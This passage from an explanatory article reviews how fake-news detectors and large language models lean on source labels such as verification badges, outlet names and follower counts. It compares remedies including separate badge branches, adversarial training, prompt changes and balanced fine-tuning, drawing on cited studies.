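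Copying ENDEF exactly would not remove enough of the badge's influence. Suppose the side branch receives only the badge and the main detector receives everything. If training works perfectly, the branch gives a verified post a score of 3.0, and the combined score for the tap-water claim is 1.0, as before. The main detector's score must then be (1.0 − 0.2 × 3.0) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. After the branch is removed, the claim still gets 0.62 and passes.

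Giving the badge only to the side branch and adding the two scores instead of averaging them would together fix this. The branch would then contribute 3.0 and the main detector −2.0, so dropping the branch would leave the claim with a probability of 0.12.

This design has an advantage over deleting the badge. In the invented set, follower count and an official writing style add no information while the badge branch is present in training, so training does not push the main detector to rely on them. Developers could also replace the branch with a badge weight measured on current posts. A weight of −0.4 for the paid badge would give the claim the correct 0.08 without retraining the main detector. In a real network, what the branch learns and what the main detector learns may not separate this cleanly.

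### Training against an adversary

In *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) worked on detectors that are supposed to compare a claim with retrieved evidence. These detectors often gain little from the comparison. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, BERT had a macro F1 of 0.641 when given only the evidence and 0.653 when also given the claim.

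To discourage such shortcuts, the team added two small networks, called adversaries. One tries to judge whether a claim is true from the claim alone, the other from the evidence alone. Training alternates between improving the adversaries and changing the detector so that its own verdicts get better while theirs get worse:

quantity to minimise = detector's loss − α × claim adversary's loss − β × evidence adversary's loss

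This method improved all four detectors on claims from a fact-checking site that was not used in their training. The macro F1 of one detector, DeClarE, rose from 0.533 to 0.581 on PolitiFact, which is still low for a choice between two answers. None of the four rival methods scored above 0.547. The best values of α and β differed widely between detectors, so the method needs careful tuning. Some of the detectors received information about publishers and speakers, but the adversaries received only the words, so the study doesn't show whether the method reduces trust in particular sources.

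An adversary would have to guess the badge from the detector's internal summary of a post, because the detector can't change the badge itself, which is a raw 1 or 0. But true posts have badges far more often than false ones, so a summary that helps to judge truth also helps to guess the badge. Removing every such clue would make the detector worse at judging truth. A fairer version looks for traces of the badge separately among true posts and among false ones. Tan and colleagues tried this version, and it scored 56% on mixed sources and 38% on the other cues, no better than ordinary training.

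### Choosing a remedy

Deleting the badge is a sensible first step for developers who have no counterexamples, especially if the classifier uses no other account fields. If the classifier does use other account fields, balancing the data with real counterexamples has the best experimental support. A separate badge branch is worth testing where the badge still carries some information, since developers can adjust the branch's weight later.

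The table compares these remedies with the two from earlier sections. Its third column is based on the assumption that the other fields are related to truth only through the badge.

| Remedy | Needs counterexamples? | Handles correlated fields? | Cost where the badge is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting counterexamples | Yes, often thousands | Mostly | Depends on how many developers add |
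| Paired copies of every post | No | No | Loses all the badge's information |
| Removing the badge | No | No | Loses all the badge's information |
| Random hiding | No | No | None while the badge is visible, but the trust remains |
| Reweighting | Yes, and a few dominate training | Mostly | Depends on the weights |
| Subsampling | Yes | Mostly | Depends on how far developers balance, and loses training posts |
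| Worst-group training | Yes | Mostly | Loses most of the badge's information and may overcorrect |
| Retraining the last layer | Yes, held out from training | Mostly | Loses most of the badge's information |
| Separate badge branch | Some | Mostly, if the scores add up | Loses the badge's information unless developers put a weight back |
| Adversarial training | Some | In theory, but weak in tests | Can also remove clues to the truth |

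## Do language models that check facts also lean on source labels?

A large language model can judge a post without training on labelled posts. A user puts the post and account details into a prompt and asks whether the claim is true. Such a model has no fitted weight for verification badges, but it may have learned from its training text to treat some sources as more reliable than others. That text probably includes many remarks about which newspapers are reliable and what a badge meant before and after X began selling it.

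A developer can still run the flip test by submitting the tap-water claim twice, once with the words "verified account" and once without, and comparing the answers. If the words raise the probability of "true" from 0.50 to 0.73, the flip effect is 1.0. Adding false posts from verified accounts to a training set has no effect on a model that never trains on it, so developers must instead change the prompt or train the model further.

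No published study appears to have tested a language model with a verified badge in the prompt. Researchers have tested outlet names, types of institution, follower counts, jobs, nationalities and other labels. Some labels had large effects and others almost none, so a result for one label may not hold for the badge.

### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and came from different sources. The model had to choose one of the two answers. The researchers calculated:

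source preference = probability of an answer with the sources shown − its probability with the sources hidden

The models could use the type of source as a cue, but not a particular outlet's reputation, because the sources were invented. Across 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, the models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts.

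Using the source was reasonable here because nothing else distinguished the two equally plausible facts. The study shows that models have a default ranking of sources, but not that the ranking would override good evidence.

Repetition could override the ranking of sources. When a social media account's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a single table from a government agency. Identical tables from two different accounts had a similar effect. But when one table named both accounts as its source, the models still favoured the agency's table. The effect evidently came from the repeated text, not the number of sources. A false claim that many accounts copy might therefore override an official correction that appears once.

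Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models news stories with the same content but different real outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and larger models tended to have stronger preferences. The team also used real articles about 3,855 news events, three for each event, from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose.

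Some models did not reliably connect an outlet with its social media account. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the outlet's name, but 53% when given its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such errors by imitating trusted names.

### Follower counts, jobs and past posts

Follower count is the cue most like a verification badge in these experiments, and the results conflict. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models tended to side with the social media account that had more followers. When Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with their follower counts, some models favoured larger followings and others favoured smaller ones. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured smaller followings when asked directly but larger ones when choosing between stories, so asking a model which sources it prefers can't replace a flip test.

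In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) came closest to testing how a language model would judge a post on a platform. In October 2026, they gave seven commercial models 800 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Each prompt included a profile of the person posting, with details such as a handle, city, job, follower count and fact-checking history. The researchers changed only the job, for example from line cook to accountant.

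A person's job hardly affected how much the models doubted them, and none of the models doubted people with lower-status jobs more. Six of the models rated how likely each claim was to be false on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest average difference was 0.7 points, with claims from people in lower-status jobs rated less likely to be false.

Past posts had a larger effect. When the profile stated that two earlier posts had been false, the six models' ratings rose by 1.3 to 7.0 points. But this barely changed the one-word verdicts of "true" or "false" from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

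It makes sense for an account's record to count more than its owner's job. The small effects are weak evidence that the models don't rely heavily on a verification badge, because a badge is a different signal from a job, and AlDahoul and Zaki do not report the effect of follower count. PolitiFact publishes its ratings, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training, and the account could matter more for a new claim.

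### When the source outweighs the content

A preference does more harm if it leads a model to choose worse information. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened when 12 models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The cue was the website that supplied each item. The researchers first worked out which websites each model favoured or avoided when items met the same requirements. They then compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only cases where the model selected exactly one.

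When the model neither favoured nor avoided either website, it typically chose the worse item 19% of the time. The rate rose to 68% when the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, and fell to 2% when the websites were reversed.

Some of this preference came from differences between the items themselves. Hiding the websites' names and addresses reduced the average advantage of favoured sites by 5.8 percentage points and the disadvantage of avoided sites by 5.9. Among the most common websites, the typical advantage was 15 points and the typical disadvantage was 18, so much of the preference probably remained after the names and addresses were hidden.

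Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the website's name by swapping the web addresses on pairs of items and leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. For products, a favoured address raised the selection rate by 19 to 65 points, depending on the model. This flip test shows that a source label alone can have a large effect, but choosing a product is a different task from deciding whether a claim is true.

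Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested models that can read images. They put the names or logos of eight news outlets on screenshots of the same articles and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". In the model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "Yes" ranged from 6.3 for *The New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. The outlet's name was the cue. (Liao and Cao call one of their page designs "verified", but they mean the look of a broadsheet newspaper, not an account badge.)

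They also wrote a well-sourced version of each article and a version with anonymous sources and sensational wording. The poorly sourced version still had an 83% probability of "Yes" when attributed to a reputable outlet, while the well-sourced version had only 27% when attributed to a disreputable one. The outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. This ratio ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 across seven models. An individual author's name had much less effect.

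Liao and Cao conclude that the models defer to the outlet over the evidence, but their question makes this look worse than it is. They asked whether the *source* was credible, and the outlet's identity is highly relevant to that. A reader could reasonably keep trusting Reuters after one weak article. When they instead asked whether an article cited specific sources, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet.

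A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. They varied how one source described its methods and statistics, then measured how far the model's answer moved towards that source:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

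A result of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the source in question. In one example, the other sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49%. The analyst's margin of error was impossibly small for the number of customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the margin as suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52–55%. The midpoint of that range gives a reliance on the analyst of (53.5 − 82) ÷ (49 − 82), or about 0.86.

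Overall, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods gave a source about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid ones. Yet when the team asked the models to review the retention claim by itself, the models identified the error at least 95% of the time. They did worse on a marketing claim, where the best model caught an impossible figure only 23% of the time, so part of the problem was a lack of statistical skill.

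The effect of a label can also depend on the topic. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics. They presented each statement under ten conditions, such as hiding the author or attributing the statement to another AI model or to a person of a particular nationality.

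Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement by 6 percentage points across all topics, but by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the official position.

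These results are weak evidence about fact-checking, because agreeing with a political opinion is different from judging whether a claim is true, but they are another reason to report flip tests by topic.

### When labels affect people more than models

Models are not always more sensitive to labels than people. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating tradition as proof. The label stated whether a human, an AI or some combination of the two had written the comments, and one group saw no label.

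People rated the fallacious comments at about 3.4 when the label was "human" or "human with AI assistance", but between 2.4 and 2.6 in the other groups. The label made little difference to their ratings of sound comments. The models' ratings were much the same under every label.

A badge could still influence the models, because it suggests that an account is official, whereas a human author is not obviously more logical than an AI. The models varied in how well they recognised bad reasoning. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated sound comments 1.2 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 0.7 points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

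Misleading patterns in text may also affect prompted models less, because they have not been trained on the biased collection. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), text shortcuts affected prompted models less than trained detectors, but the prompted models were less accurate on ordinary data. Those models are now at least a year old, so the accuracy gap may have narrowed. In AlDahoul and Zaki's more recent test, which included older models such as GPT-4o, each of the seven models still averaged only 62% to 79% accuracy across true and false claims when given no account details. Most of them ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

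### Can a better prompt reduce the preference?

The simplest remedy is to leave the badge out of the prompt. This requires no retraining, but the account's name or writing style may still reveal the source. Developers who want to keep the account details can instead tell the model how to use them, though such instructions have worked inconsistently.

Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-wing and centrist outlets. When Song and colleagues told five models that a product's source had no relation to its price, the selection rate of items from favoured websites changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Telling the models that the avoided retailer was usually cheap lowered that rate by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

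Supplying missing facts is a better approach. Song and colleagues noticed models choosing a product because its retailer usually offered low prices, even though the listing gave no price. When the team added the same suitable price to both products, the models chose the favoured source 3 to 28 points less often. For the tap-water claim, this would mean giving the model the water company's test results.

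Liao and Cao had more success when they told the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which reduced the outlet's effect by 89%. But that instruction also changes the question from whether the source is credible to whether the article is well supported. They also tried steering, which adjusts the numbers inside the network that represent credibility. Steering reduced the gap between reputable and disreputable outlets by 41% and kept three-quarters of the model's sensitivity to the content.

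Pradhan and Goley found that a general instruction to think critically did almost nothing. They then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for, and concluded that even this produced "blanket skepticism". In their data, though, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more selective. GPT-5.4's reliance on the source fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 relied more on the source in both cases. Such a checklist is impractical because its author must know which errors to expect.

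### Further training on balanced examples

Song and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether varied examples can reduce a language model's reliance on a source. They trained three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, to choose the better product in each of 5,000 pairs, and controlled how often a particular source supplied the better one. They then tested the models on pairs in which both products met the user's requirements equally well.

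The researchers first used invented sources, so the models had no prior associations with them. They then repeated the experiment with Amazon, which all three models already favoured over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

| How often the source had the better product in training | Invented source chosen in the test | Amazon chosen in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | About 50% | 54–63% |
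| 50% of pairs | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% of pairs | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% of pairs | 25–29% | 18–25% |

Balanced training almost eliminated the preference for Amazon, and unbalanced training created a preference for a made-up source. Every training set had 5,000 pairs, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. The results match the formula used for the badge, which gives a weight of ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.4, to a source that supplies the better product in 80% of pairs, and a weight of zero to a source that supplies it in half of them.

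This is good evidence that balanced examples can weaken a model's existing preference. But the models were small, their preference for Amazon was mild, and the test used the same kind of choice as the training. The result does not show whether balanced examples of Amazon and eBay would also weaken a preference between two newspapers, or whether the models improved at choosing the better product.

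Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to keep repetition from changing its answers. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table, and rewarded the model for giving both prompts the answer it had originally given without the repetition.

Paired training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when the model compared a government source with an unnamed one. The training used only newspapers and private individuals, but the improvement extended to government agencies and social media accounts. The researchers wanted to keep the model's source preferences, and about 73% of the original preference remained in the comparison between government and unnamed sources. The result therefore shows that paired training can make a model less sensitive to a chosen cue, but not that it reduces trust in particular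 sources.

Further training can also unintentionally change how a model treats sources. AlDahoul and Zaki compared versions of OLMo-2 32B from before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The early version was slightly more likely to accept claims from people with lower-status jobs, and the final version was slightly less likely to. The change was under one percentage point, but it recurred with new sets of claims.

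The researchers searched the 866,138 conversations used in the first stage of that training but could not identify which ones caused the change. Hardly any involved a claim from someone with a named job. Developers should therefore repeat the flip test after training a model further, even for an unrelated purpose.
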